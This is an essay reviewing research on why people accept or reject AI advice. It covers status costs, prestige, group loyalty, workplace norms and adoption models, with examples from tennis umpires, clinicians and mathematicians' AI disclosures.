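Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time. A manager who is right 60 percent of the time but feels 85 percent sure will reject its advice even in private. Another manager knows that their own answer has only a 60 percent chance of being right, so they follow the advice in private. But if following it in public carries a status penalty of 0.30, they will do so only when they are less than 50 percent sure of their own answer, so they reject it. An experiment could give senior and junior staff the same advice and vary whether colleagues can see the response. If power works only through confidence, the gap between how often senior and junior staff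 follow the advice should be the same in both conditions. If senior people also expect a larger status penalty, the gap should widen in public.

See and colleagues suggest addressing inflated confidence directly. Showing overconfident managers how often they have been wrong could help, but it would do little for managers who already know that the advice is better than their own judgment.

*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) argues that powerful people treat an expert's advice as a challenge and compete with the expert over who is right, because an adviser gains power when a decision-maker comes to depend on them. It reports that people who felt powerful discounted advice from experts and novices alike, while everyone else gave more weight to experts.

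These four experiments would be some of the most relevant evidence on rank and advice, but they are not safe to rely on. According to Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data in Francesca Gino's joint papers, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four. Critics have accused her of fabricating data in at least four studies, which she denies, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

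In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of Gino's claims against Harvard but did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked the judge to reconsider one claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). None of this shows that the data in the 2012 paper are false, but the idea that experts threaten powerful people needs support from data that Gino did not handle. She was not an author of the paper by See and colleagues.

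### Threats to professional identity

Professionals may resist AI because it can do the work that sets them apart. *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl, 2022) distinguishes threats to doctors' capabilities from threats to the recognition they receive for their expertise. In its survey of medical students and doctors, those who felt AI threatened their professional identity were more resistant to it.

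Only the loss of recognition is a status cost. A doctor who fears losing a skill may be worried about self-image, future employment, or patients who will need that skill when the software fails. The survey also does not show whether distrust of AI or the sense of threat came first. Doctors who already distrust AI may describe it as a threat because they expect hospitals to use it badly.

Taking advice can also threaten a person's authority. See and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that managers sometimes resist decision aids because they fear losing power. A formula that ranks job applicants takes away some of a manager's discretion even if nobody thinks less of the manager for using it. A threat to status or authority might be one reason the national security professionals in the study by Logg and colleagues discounted advice.

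Doctors who reject an AI program because they think it is unreliable should use it more once they see that it outperforms them. The same evidence could increase resistance among doctors who reject the program because it threatens their place as experts. Researchers could test for this difference by showing doctors different track records for the same program, then measuring how accurate they believe it is and how much they use it. If doctors believed the better record but used the program less, doubt about its accuracy would not explain the drop.

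### Tennis umpires and a machine that can overrule them

Starting in 2006, professional tennis players could challenge line calls at many tournaments. When they did, a stadium screen showed where the Hawk-Eye camera system had recorded the ball landing. If the call was wrong, the umpire had to reverse it in front of the players and the crowd. Hawk-Eye's reported average error is 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of the width of a tennis ball.

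*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's tennis matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 from afterwards. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the balls landed in both periods, so the researchers could tell whether an official's first call was right even if nobody had challenged it.

Under the new system, officials became more willing to call close balls "in". Before it, they wrongly called "in" on about 25 percent of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. That rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, according to the November 2026 version of the paper. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

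Officials may have called more balls in to avoid the extra dispute that a wrong "out" call can cause. Under the rules, a wrong "out" call stops play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can argue about that decision too. A successful challenge to an "in" call during a rally ends the point, because the ball was out.

Fear of public correction alone explains the change less well. Among mistakes within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34 percent of wrong "in" calls but only 22 percent of wrong "out" calls. An umpire who cared only about minimizing the number of reversals would therefore have called more close balls out. Umpires did the opposite, which suggests that they cared more about the consequences of a reversal than about the number of reversals. However, these rates are averages from after the change and may differ for the closest balls.

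Officials may also have learned from Hawk-Eye that they were calling too many balls out. Before the new system, they made 8.3 wrong "out" calls and 5.6 wrong "in" calls per 100 balls near the line. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, at 6.3 and 6.2. Learning would also explain why, within matches, officials who had just had an "out" call reversed were more likely to call later close balls in. But they responded less strongly to the reversal of an "in" call, which suggests that learning is not the whole explanation.

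An earlier version of the paper attributed the change to the psychological cost of being overruled by AI. Almog and colleagues now say that their data cannot separate the effects of shame or concern for reputation from those of learning or the different rules for correcting each mistake. The data also cannot show whether officials would have responded the same way to a human reviewer.

The change is also somewhat uncertain. The paper measures it as the difference between the rise in errors just outside the line and the fall just inside it, which was 14.5 points. Among tournaments that appear in both periods, the difference was 10.2 points and no longer statistically significant.

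Hawk-Eye's effect on umpires' overall accuracy looks smaller than it first did. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) reported that umpires generally became more accurate once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. In the latest version of the study, the error rate within 100 mm of the line fell by only 1.1 points, which could be chance. For serves within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 points.

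The umpires' own rank may have mattered. The change seemed larger in the early rounds than from the quarter-finals on, when tournaments tend to use their best officials. Established umpires may have felt less threatened by a reversal, or they may have been better at judging close balls. The later matches also had more at stake, and Almog and colleagues did not formally test the difference.

The umpires made their calls before Hawk-Eye checked them, so they were not receiving advice. But many organisations could also use AI to check decisions after people have made them. Almog and colleagues calculate that the change in the umpires' behaviour made Hawk-Eye less valuable if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call. In medicine, missing a disease is often much worse than a false alarm, so a hospital would need to know which mistakes its doctors had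 started making because they wanted to avoid an embarrassing correction.

In 2025, Wimbledon went further and replaced all 300 of its line judges with Hawk-Eye (Armstrong, 2025, *You still cannot be serious!*). Professionals who see a checking system as the first step towards their own replacement have a reason to resist it that is unrelated to embarrassment.

### Why people defer to prestige

The adviser's rank can matter even more than that of the person advised. In *The Evolution of Prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) explain why. Humans learn much of what they know by copying others, and they do better by copying the most skilled. Skilled people have no reason to let everyone watch and question them, so learners offer respect and favours in return for access. Newcomers who cannot yet judge skill can copy whoever receives this respect. Henrich and Gil-White contrast prestige, which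 people grant freely, with dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it.

This theory explains why deference is useful and why it can go wrong. If people defer to someone because others do, that person's reputation can outlast their skill. Learners also cannot always tell which of a successful person's habits led to the success, so they may copy all of them. People may then listen to an admired surgeon's views on investment.

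Status characteristics theory, developed by the sociologist Joseph Berger and others, describes how rank emerges in groups working on a shared task. Members form expectations about who will contribute most, based on characteristics they can see. These can be specific, such as a record of solving similar problems, or diffuse, such as gender or education, which people associate with general competence. Unless something shows that a diffuse characteristic is irrelevant, people tend to act as if it mattered. They give members they expect to be more competent more chances to speak, and defer to them more often in disagreements.

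If this theory is right, it is hard to tell whether people follow an adviser because of status or accuracy. Rank alone may lead them to believe that an adviser is more likely to be right, so they think they are judging the quality of the advice. Researchers can detect the influence of rank only by keeping the advice the same and changing who gives it.

### The same content from different people

*Gender Gaps in Technology Diffusion* (BenYishay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment in Malawi in which researchers randomly assigned men or women to learn a new farming technique and teach it to others in their village. The women learned and remembered the technique as well as the men did, but the other farmers thought them less able and learned less from them. When the researchers offered small rewards for successful teaching, the women performed as well as the men.

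This looks more like a mistaken belief about competence than a status cost of following advice. The farmers underrated the women's ability, which is enough to explain why they listened to them less. Some men may also have worried about what neighbours would think if they took lessons from a woman, but the experiment does not isolate that motive. Rewarded women put more effort into teaching, and farmers who had more contact with them came to think better of their ability, which suggests that the farmers' beliefs could change.

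Experts judging work in their own field are also influenced by the author's name. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only Inoua's name, 65 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 23 percent of those who saw only Smith's.

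The reviewers could have been rational even though the paper was the same in every case. Suppose 80 percent of a laureate's papers are sound and 40 percent of an unknown author's are. A reviewer whose judgments are right 80 percent of the time judges a paper unsound. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is sound is 50 percent if the laureate wrote it but only 14 percent if the unknown author did. Reviewers who know they make mistakes therefore have some reason to give the laureate the benefit of the doubt.

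The author's name should matter less as the review becomes more reliable. If the reviewer is right 95 percent of the time, the same two chances are 17 and 3 percent, so the gap shrinks from 36 points to 14. An editor also wants the reviewer's independent opinion of the paper, and a reviewer who adjusts for the name is repeating information the editor already has.

These two experiments asked people to learn from someone's teaching or to judge someone's work. Gangadharan, Maitra and colleagues (2025), in *Do Advisors’ Status and Identity Shape Adherence to Advice?*, varied an adviser's rank directly. More than 3,000 farmers in India played a social dilemma game, in which each player's own interest conflicts with the group's. The farmers were more likely to follow advice from high-status people or members of their own group, even when it went against what people normally did. The results also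 matched the farmers' behaviour in a real agricultural advisory programme.

In a social dilemma, how well a player does depends on what the others do, and there is no correct answer as there is when people estimate the price of a degree or the number of coins in a jar. A farmer might follow a high-status adviser expecting other players to do the same, so some of the adviser's influence may come from helping people coordinate. The experiment still shows that the same message has more effect when it comes from someone of higher rank.

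High-status people often control resources too, so it is harder to tell whether these advisers' influence comes from status or power. Benistant (2026), in *Social Influence*, has registered a trial that will compare advisers with higher monetary or symbolic rank. Benistant predicts that people will follow higher-ranked advisers more closely in both cases, possibly more so when the rank is monetary.

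### Prestige and track records

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people rely on prestige even when they could look at results. He says people want to associate with prestigious people, and checking up on them would spoil the association. Patients, students and clients therefore let the leading figures in medicine, education and law decide how to run those fields, and take little interest in outcome-based methods such as track records, experiments, pay based on results and prediction markets.

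If Hanson is right, better evidence about an adviser's accuracy will change behaviour less than one would expect. People would still prefer a famous adviser after learning that an obscure one has a better record. They might avoid looking at the famous adviser's record, because a bad one would force them to choose between following someone they admire and getting better advice.

But prestige is often the best information people have. A patient cannot run a trial of every surgeon in the city, and a surgeon who takes the hardest cases may have worse results than a less skilled colleague. *Trust is a two way street* points out that people have to judge advice by other signals when they do not know how accurate it is. The paper also cites evidence that people give more weight to experts and are reluctant to follow advisers who have been wrong before. This fits the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues,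 in which signs of an adviser's quality most strongly predicted how much weight people gave advice.

People also take an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy, although *Trust is a two way street* describes the relationship between the two as weak to nonexistent.

*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) shows that people can judge an adviser poorly even when prestige plays no part. In the experiment, 307 people guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of mostly green and some blue balls, after a computerised adviser named a colour. Half of the advisers were always right, and the other half were right only half the time. The first piece of advice was free, and participants could then pay a small amount for a second piece from the same adviser.

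The first piece of advice was evidence of the adviser's quality. If 70 percent of the balls are green, a perfect adviser will name green 70 percent of the time and a defective one 50 percent. After hearing "green", a participant should put the chance that the adviser is perfect at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58 percent. After hearing "blue", the chance is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 38 percent, which is too low for more advice to be worth buying.

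About half of the participants did not change their view of the adviser, and the first piece of advice had no effect on whether people bought the second. Many instead seemed inclined to repeat their last decision about buying advice if their last guess had been right, although each round had a new adviser and the previous result gave no information about that adviser.

This only partly supports Hanson. The clue was subtle, and Bregolin and colleagues did not pay people for accurate beliefs about the adviser. Participants did notice whether they had won, but they drew the wrong lesson from it. Someone who cannot learn much from results may do better relying on an adviser's reputation, provided that other people based that reputation on better evidence.

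Hanson's argument is therefore most convincing where a good track record exists and is easy to read. An organisation can often produce such a record for an AI system by running the system on thousands of past cases with known outcomes.

### The rank of an AI adviser

AI systems seem to have some standing as specialists. In terms of status characteristics theory, participants in experiments by Logg and colleagues who gave more weight to an algorithm's estimates expected it to be good at that specific task. This expectation does not extend to every task, since people still prefer a human for tasks they think require personal treatment.

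A good record does not reliably raise an AI system's standing. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, many people rejected a model they had seen outperform a human. Famous human experts can often keep their standing after a visible mistake because people have other reasons to admire them, but an AI system lacks this protection if its standing depends entirely on its performance.

According to the theory of prestige, people show respect to skilled humans partly to gain access to them, but anyone can use a chatbot without showing it respect. Consulting a leading professor can also show that a person has good connections, while consulting a program that everyone in the office already has does not. Following an AI may therefore bring less reflected prestige than following an eminent person, even when the AI is more accurate.

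This may be why doctors in the study by Shaffer and colleagues clearly lost standing by consulting a computer but not by consulting an expert colleague. But the experiment did not vary how eminent the colleague or the computer was, so it cannot show whether consulting a more prestigious program would have hurt the doctors' standing less.

The earlier experiments by Arkes and colleagues come closer to testing this. The penalty remained even when the program came from a prestigious medical centre. The centre's prestige may have made the program seem more accurate without making its user seem more skilled. A better program could even lower the user's rating, because observers can give the program more of the credit.

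That experiment is from 2007, when few patients would have had an opinion about AI companies. Today a well-known developer's name could suggest accuracy, make a decision easier to defend, and put off people who dislike the company, all at the same time. A manager who follows a famous model and turns out to be wrong can at least say that many others trusted it, which protects the manager from blame but does not earn respect for good judgment.

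An AI system's lack of ordinary rank might also make its advice easier to accept. A director who accepts a rival's advice may strengthen the rival's claim to the director's job, but a program does not compete for promotion. The people who choose, run and interpret the program may still be competing, however. If directors come to depend on a data team's model, the team gains influence, so directors may resist the model to limit that influence.

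Experimenters could measure how much the source's rank matters by giving senior and junior staff the same advice with the same verified track record. The advice could come from a famous AI company, an unknown one, a respected expert or a junior colleague. Participants would rate how likely the advice was to be right, and half would expect colleagues to see their response. If participants rated the famous company and the unknown one as equally accurate, but followed the famous one more often only when they expected colleagues to see their response, the famous company's rank would be lowering the status cost of taking its advice.

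## Group loyalty, group norms and the spread of AI use

People can lose others' respect for following advice without looking any less competent. If a member of a gun club tells the others that a chatbot has persuaded him that gun control reduces crime, they may think him as clever as before but doubt his loyalty. In the experiment by Gangadharan and colleagues, farmers followed advice more readily when it came from their own group. But loyalty may make people less willing to follow advice that contradicts what their group believes.

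### Why a wrong belief can pay

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, describes a process called identity-protective cognition, in which people judge evidence partly by whether accepting it would set them at odds with their own group. The argument starts from how little one person's opinion affects a public question. Suppose a better referendum result would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and the chance that one vote decides the result is one in ten million. The expected gain from voting the right way is then a tenth of a cent. The same voter might lose friends or customers by openly taking the other side. The voter is therefore better off sharing the group's view, even if it is false, as long as

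chance that the belief decides the outcome × benefit of the better outcome < value of the standing lost with the group

Kahan claims that people examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence, and more readily recognise someone as an expert if that person agrees with their side. Kahan does not claim that they make this calculation. Identity-protective cognition goes further than an ordinary status cost because it changes what people believe. People who only feared their friends' reaction could accept the evidence in private and keep quiet about it.

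The argument is weaker for people whose decisions have direct consequences. A doctor who misreads an X-ray harms a patient and may face a lawsuit. Legislators are somewhere in between, because each of their votes counts for more than a citizen's but their party can end their careers.

### The experiment on numeracy and its critics

In Kahan's best-known experiment, published with Ellen Peters and others in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), 1,111 American adults were asked to interpret a small table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse. Among patients who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The users did worse, since 75 percent of them improved, compared with 84 percent of the others. But many people conclude that the cream works because 223 is the largest number.

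Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban reduced crime and sometimes that it did not.

People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question. On the handgun question, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Partisans with weak mathematical skills were about 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their side, and the gap was about 45 points for those with strong skills. Kahan and colleagues concluded that able people use their ability to defend their group's position. If so, choosing more capable officials would not make a government better at accepting unwelcome advice.

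That conclusion has not held up well. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with a preregistered analysis plan and did not find that better numeracy made people's answers more partisan. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no such link in a large US probability sample either. People at every level of skill might still read such tables with about the same political bias.

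A more basic objection is that loyalty may not cause the bias. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed Americans the photograph and elite credentials of a fictional scientist and asked whether he was an expert on climate change. When he described climate change as an established risk, people with individualistic values were more than 70 percentage points less likely than those with egalitarian values to call him an expert. When he described the evidence as unsettled, the egalitarians were more than 50 points less likely than the individualists to do so.

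But someone who cares only about the truth could also judge the scientist by his conclusion. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that a claim is false, and thinks that experts are right 90 percent of the time and everyone else half the time. The reader also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the scientist is an expert. If the scientist says the claim is false, the reader should raise that chance to 62 percent under Bayes' rule. If he says it is true, the reader should lower it to 26 percent. A reader who started out 90 percent sure that the claim was true would reach the opposite verdicts from the same credentials, although neither reader is protecting a group.

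Druckman and McGrath (2019) argue that, in research on climate opinion, people who want to be accurate but trust different sources can look just like people defending an identity. The philosopher Neil Levy goes further in *Bad Beliefs* (2021) and argues that people who reject expert advice are often reasoning sensibly from the sources they have learned to trust. On this view, an AI system that contradicts someone's party has a credibility problem, and a good record on questions the person can check should help. That record will help much less if the person is protecting their place in the group.

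Most of the experiments can't separate the two accounts, because participants answered anonymously and had no friends watching. Kahan's theory requires that people stay loyal out of habit even where loyalty brings them no benefit. Paying people for accuracy provides a partial test. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by more than half. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have been a display of party support, which people gave up when it cost them a little money. That is closer to an ordinary status cost than to a change in what people believe.

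People can also distrust experts for reasons other than loyalty or doubt. *Ignoring Good Advice* (Ronayne and Sgroi, 2018) reports an online experiment in which 1,503 people guessed coin tosses and answered IQ test questions. Their scores set their chance of winning a bonus. Each person could then swap their answers for another participant's, and the instructions explained how this would change their chance of winning. People accepted less than 3 percent of the swaps that would have lowered their chance, so they understood the offer. Yet they turned down about 25 percent of the swaps that would have raised it.

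Participants refused another participant's answers more often when that person had done better through skill than through luck. Paying that person $100 instead of 50 cents lowered acceptance by 5.5 percentage points, although the payment did not change the quality of the answers. Ronayne and Sgroi attribute the refusals partly to envy and partly to the sunk cost fallacy, in this case a reluctance to give up answers that participants had worked to produce. But when pay was equal, more envious people accepted good answers more often, perhaps because they wanted to catch up. High pay for the other participant removed this effect.

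The same paper reports a survey of 3,096 people who voted in Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership. Those who thought experts were overpaid also said that expert advice had influenced them less. The survey cannot show whether the view about pay or the resistance to advice came first, but it suggests that some apparent tribal hostility to experts is resentment of their rank and pay. An AI adviser is not paid, but people may similarly resent the company that sells it.

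### Whether people see AI advice as partisan

People may treat an AI system's answers as coming from one political side. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked 10,007 Americans to judge answers that 24 language models gave to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in most of the models. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them. The subject had already become a party issue by July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality.

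People can still take an AI's advice when they perceive it as slanted. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) had 299 Republicans and Democrats discuss political questions with models made to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants moved toward the model's position even when it conflicted with their own party's. They risked little by departing from their party's view, because the conversations were private and many of the topics were obscure enough that they may not have known what their party thought.

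General attitudes to AI were not strongly partisan in 2025 either. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. A reputation for political slant may therefore matter mainly when the advice is political. It would be a more serious barrier if it also affected advice on other subjects, for example if a council rejected a flood forecast because the other party liked the company behind it.

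None of these studies tested whether following AI advice makes a person look disloyal. A direct test would give partisans the same unwelcome AI recommendation and vary whether members of their own party, members of the other party or nobody would see how they respond.

### Image and social pressure in models of adoption

Loyalty to a workplace or profession is usually less dramatic than loyalty to a political party, but members still learn what their group expects of them. Researchers who study why employees adopt new software have measured this directly for decades. They started with Fred Davis's 1989 technology acceptance model, which predicts that people will intend to use a system if they consider it useful and easy to use.

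Venkatesh and Davis (2000) extended the model and called the result TAM2. They added two social variables:

- Subjective norm is a person's belief that people who matter to them think they should use the system.
- Image is how far a person believes that using the system raises their status in their social group. The questionnaire asks, for example, whether people who use the system have more prestige than those who do not.

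In TAM2, a subjective norm can affect use in three ways. An employee may comply with a boss's wishes without thinking the system is good. The employee may infer from other people's approval that the system is useful. Or the employee may expect to gain standing by using it and count that gain as part of its usefulness. Only the third is a status effect, since the first often reflects the boss's power and the second is a judgment about quality.

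Venkatesh and Davis tested the model by surveying 156 employees at four organisations three times as new systems came into use. Use was voluntary at two of the organisations and compulsory at the other two. The subjective norm directly raised people's intention to use the system only where use was compulsory, and this effect had faded three months after the system's introduction. Employees also relied less on other people's views of the system's usefulness once they had used it themselves. The effect through image did not fade in the same way, which makes sense because people learn how well software works by using it, but their colleagues can still admire them for using it.

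In 2003, Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues combined eight earlier models into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). They merged subjective norm, image and similar variables into one called "social influence", which again predicted intentions where use was compulsory but had no significant effect where use was voluntary.

The merger removed much of the content relevant to status, so this result doesn't show that colleagues' opinions are unimportant when people are free to choose. The final UTAUT scale covers whether people important to the respondent think they should use the system and whether management has supported it, but not prestige. Surveys of AI adoption that use this scale therefore provide little evidence about status.

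TAM2 also treats image as a benefit. Its questions cover how much standing people gain by using a system, so they are poorly suited to measuring the competence penalty that observers impose on AI users. Both models predict whether someone will use a system, which is a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice.

### Why peer influence is hard to prove

If people copy colleagues, adoption should spread along friendships and working relationships. In the classic study of this idea, Coleman, Katz and Menzel examined how doctors took up the antibiotic tetracycline after its release in late 1953. They used pharmacists' prescription records to find when each of 125 doctors in four Midwestern cities first prescribed it. They also asked doctors to name their friends and the colleagues they turned to for advice or discussed cases with.

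Doctors named by many colleagues adopted the drug sooner than isolated doctors. In the first months, doctors with ties to each other also tended to start using it at about the same time. Coleman, Katz and Menzel concluded that use of the drug had spread from doctor to doctor, and their 1966 book, *Medical Innovation*, became a standard example of social contagion.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) went back to the data with a simple worry. Drug companies had advertised tetracycline heavily during the same months, and advertising can make doctors adopt together even if none of them pays attention to the others. A simple version of the statistical problem is

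chance of adopting this month = a + b × (share of colleagues who have adopted) + c × (advertising this month)

Suppose colleagues have no influence, so b is zero, but growing advertising raises the monthly chance of adopting from 10 percent to 20 and then 30 percent over three months. The share of colleagues who have already adopted at the start of each month is then 0, 10 and 28 percent. An analyst who leaves advertising out of the equation will see doctors become more likely to adopt as more of their colleagues adopt, and will attribute the whole increase to colleagues' influence.

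When Van den Bulte and Lilien added data on advertising in medical journals, the evidence of contagion disappeared. But Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011) accounted for marketing in a later study of a different drug and still found that colleagues influenced doctors' prescribing.

Peer influence is especially hard to isolate in the spread of AI use. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. Over those months people saw more of their colleagues using AI, but the models also improved and employers bought more licences. If AI use rises in an office after its most respected member starts using it, any of these could be the cause.

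Even proof that a practice spreads from colleague to colleague would not show why people copy it. A doctor who starts prescribing a drug after a colleague does may have learned that it works, may want the colleague's respect, or may not want to be the only one using it if something goes wrong. Experiments can help separate these reasons because the researcher controls what colleagues appear to do.

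### An experiment on norms and regret

Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in the UK to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis. The employee can ask a senior analyst for help or use an AI tool such as ChatGPT, and sees which option colleagues (or, in some versions, a manager) usually choose. The employee then either follows the norm or breaks it, and the client dislikes the report. Participants rated how much they would regret the choice on a five-point scale.

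Regret was 0.89 points higher when the employee had used AI than when they had asked the analyst. Breaking the norm raised regret by only 0.25 points. Whether the norm came from colleagues or the manager made no significant difference, though the story gave few signs of the manager's higher rank.

The averages for the four combinations, which follow from the paper's group results, give a clearer picture:

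| | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employee used AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Employee asked the analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |

After a bad result, people who had used AI regretted it about 0.4 points less if the workplace norm was to use AI than if it was to ask a human. People who had asked the human analyst regretted it almost equally under either norm. A firm could therefore make staff more comfortable using AI by making its use common, but in this scenario they would still feel little discomfort about avoiding it.

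This result differs from that of Bogard and Shu (2022), whose paper was the model for the experiment. They found that breaking a norm mattered more than using an algorithm, and that people preferred the algorithm when it was the normal choice. Kornowicz and colleagues found that the norm only weakened the aversion to the algorithm. They suggest the difference may come from how the two papers measured regret, or from the higher stakes in Bogard and Shu's medical and sporting scenarios.

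The regret and its reduction may both have causes other than status. If everyone at a firm uses an AI tool, a newcomer has reason to think the tool works well, so using it looks like a more sensible decision even if it turns out badly. Also, nobody in the story reacts to the employee's choice. In written answers, participants often shifted blame to the adviser. When the firm's norm was AI but the employee had asked the analyst, some blamed the analyst. An AI tool is harder to blame, which may be part of why people regretted using it more. The experiment measured imagined regret after a failure, so it cannot show how many people would have chosen AI.

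### Doctors and an X-ray tool

Interviews with doctors who had used an AI tool at work show more clearly why colleagues matter. In January 2025, a public clinic in Singapore introduced a program that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Doctors could act on a "normal" result straight away, though a radiologist still reviewed every image by the next day. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 of the 31 eligible doctors, ten individually and the rest in two groups.

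One doctor described a "herd effect" and said she might not use the tool if many others did not. Another said his team's approval would make the tool more credible. Colleagues also passed on success stories, such as a case in which the tool detected a collapsed lung and the patient received care. In all of these cases, doctors could be learning from colleagues how accurate the tool is. A doctor who sees perhaps two chest X-rays a day has little personal experience of the tool, so colleagues' experiences are useful evidence.

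Another doctor valued a common standard for legal reasons. He said that a widely used tool of recognised quality could help defend a doctor after a mistake, but a tool still being tested could not. The doctors' comfort with the program also depended on radiologists continuing to check the images and share responsibility, which is again a concern about blame rather than respect.

Kuang and colleagues also found that many doctors took the clinic's endorsement as a sign that someone had tested the program properly, whereas in standard adoption models employees may use a compulsory system simply because they have to. Some doctors still wanted more explanation, and one complained that people in their culture do what their superiors say without asking why.

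Peer influence also had limits. One doctor pointed out that widespread use does not make a tool correct, and that she would be the one to call the patient back after a mistake. Some doctors did not trust their own reading enough to act before the radiologist's report, regardless of what their colleagues did.

The doctors did not describe losing colleagues' respect for using the program, but that is weak evidence that no such cost existed. A fellow physician interviewed them face to face at their workplace, and only doctors who had used the program at least once could take part, which would have excluded anyone too embarrassed to try it. The clinic had also built the program into the ordinary viewing system, so using it revealed little about a doctor's own skill.

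### Pressure to look like an AI user

In some workplaces, using AI has become such a strong norm that people can lose standing by not using it. Hale's *Employees are faking using AI at work to impress their bosses* (October 2026) reported that fear was driving workers to lie about how much they had adopted AI. A month later, Hale's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* described employees who felt they had to use AI even when it slowed them down, and who lied about how much it had helped. McEachran's *Faking it* (2026) calls this "performative AI" and cites research in which some workers exaggerated their AI skills because they feared losing their jobs.

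The direction of change is less certain than these reports suggest. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Workers are lying less about AI* that employees surveyed by WalkMe had largely stopped faking AI expertise. Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, suggests that they have become overconfident, so he does not count this as progress.

Fear of losing a job is also a different motive from the wish for respect. An employer who can dismiss people for ignoring AI is using power, and employees may comply while privately admiring a colleague who works without it. When the pressure stops, employees who used AI only to keep their jobs have no reason to continue, while those who gained respect by using it still have one.

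How much people visibly use AI is a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. An employee can generate many summaries, show the usage figures to a manager and still reject every recommendation that conflicts with their own view. Another might ask an AI system one question a month and change a major decision because of the answer. If a firm rewards employees for the number of queries they make, they will make more queries, and their work may get worse if they use AI on tasks they could do faster alone.

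The old norm and the new one can exist in the same office. In November 2026, days after the report of workers showing off their AI use, *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* (Cawley, 2026) described younger staff concealing theirs in the hope of keeping their jobs. A manager may praise AI use in general but still think less of an employee who needed it for a report. Employees then have reason to advertise AI use on routine tasks and keep quiet about it on work meant to show their talent. People can also misjudge what their colleagues think, and correcting that mistake might change the norm.

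### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics changed its habits unusually fast. According to Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, the share of new mathematics papers posted online that acknowledged any use of AI was 4 percent in April 2026 and 25 percent in August. In August, 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions, as Quanta Magazine reported that month in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

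For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, checked by hand all 152 new papers in classical analysis and representation theory during one week in September. Of these, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics itself, eight reported using it only for tasks such as language or figures, and six said that no AI was used. The other 85, or 56 percent, made no statement.

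De Bie then asked the authors for a statement and received 33 replies. Several authors promised to add one, but some refused to name the model they had used. The publisher Springer has told the editors of a journal on whose board De Bie serves that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that all journals and conferences should require detailed statements. Kretschmer opens the essay with one, listing what an AI model did, such as checking facts, and adding that a human did all the writing.

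Authors who don't mention AI in a paper may not have used it, or may have used it without saying so. Evidence from biomedicine suggests that the second group could be large. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated from changes in word frequencies that 89 percent of open-access biomedical papers contained signs of AI-assisted writing by the end of 2025. Abrishami, in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, found that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model. The two figures cover different papers, and many authors may see no need to report help with wording, so the gap does not measure deliberate concealment.

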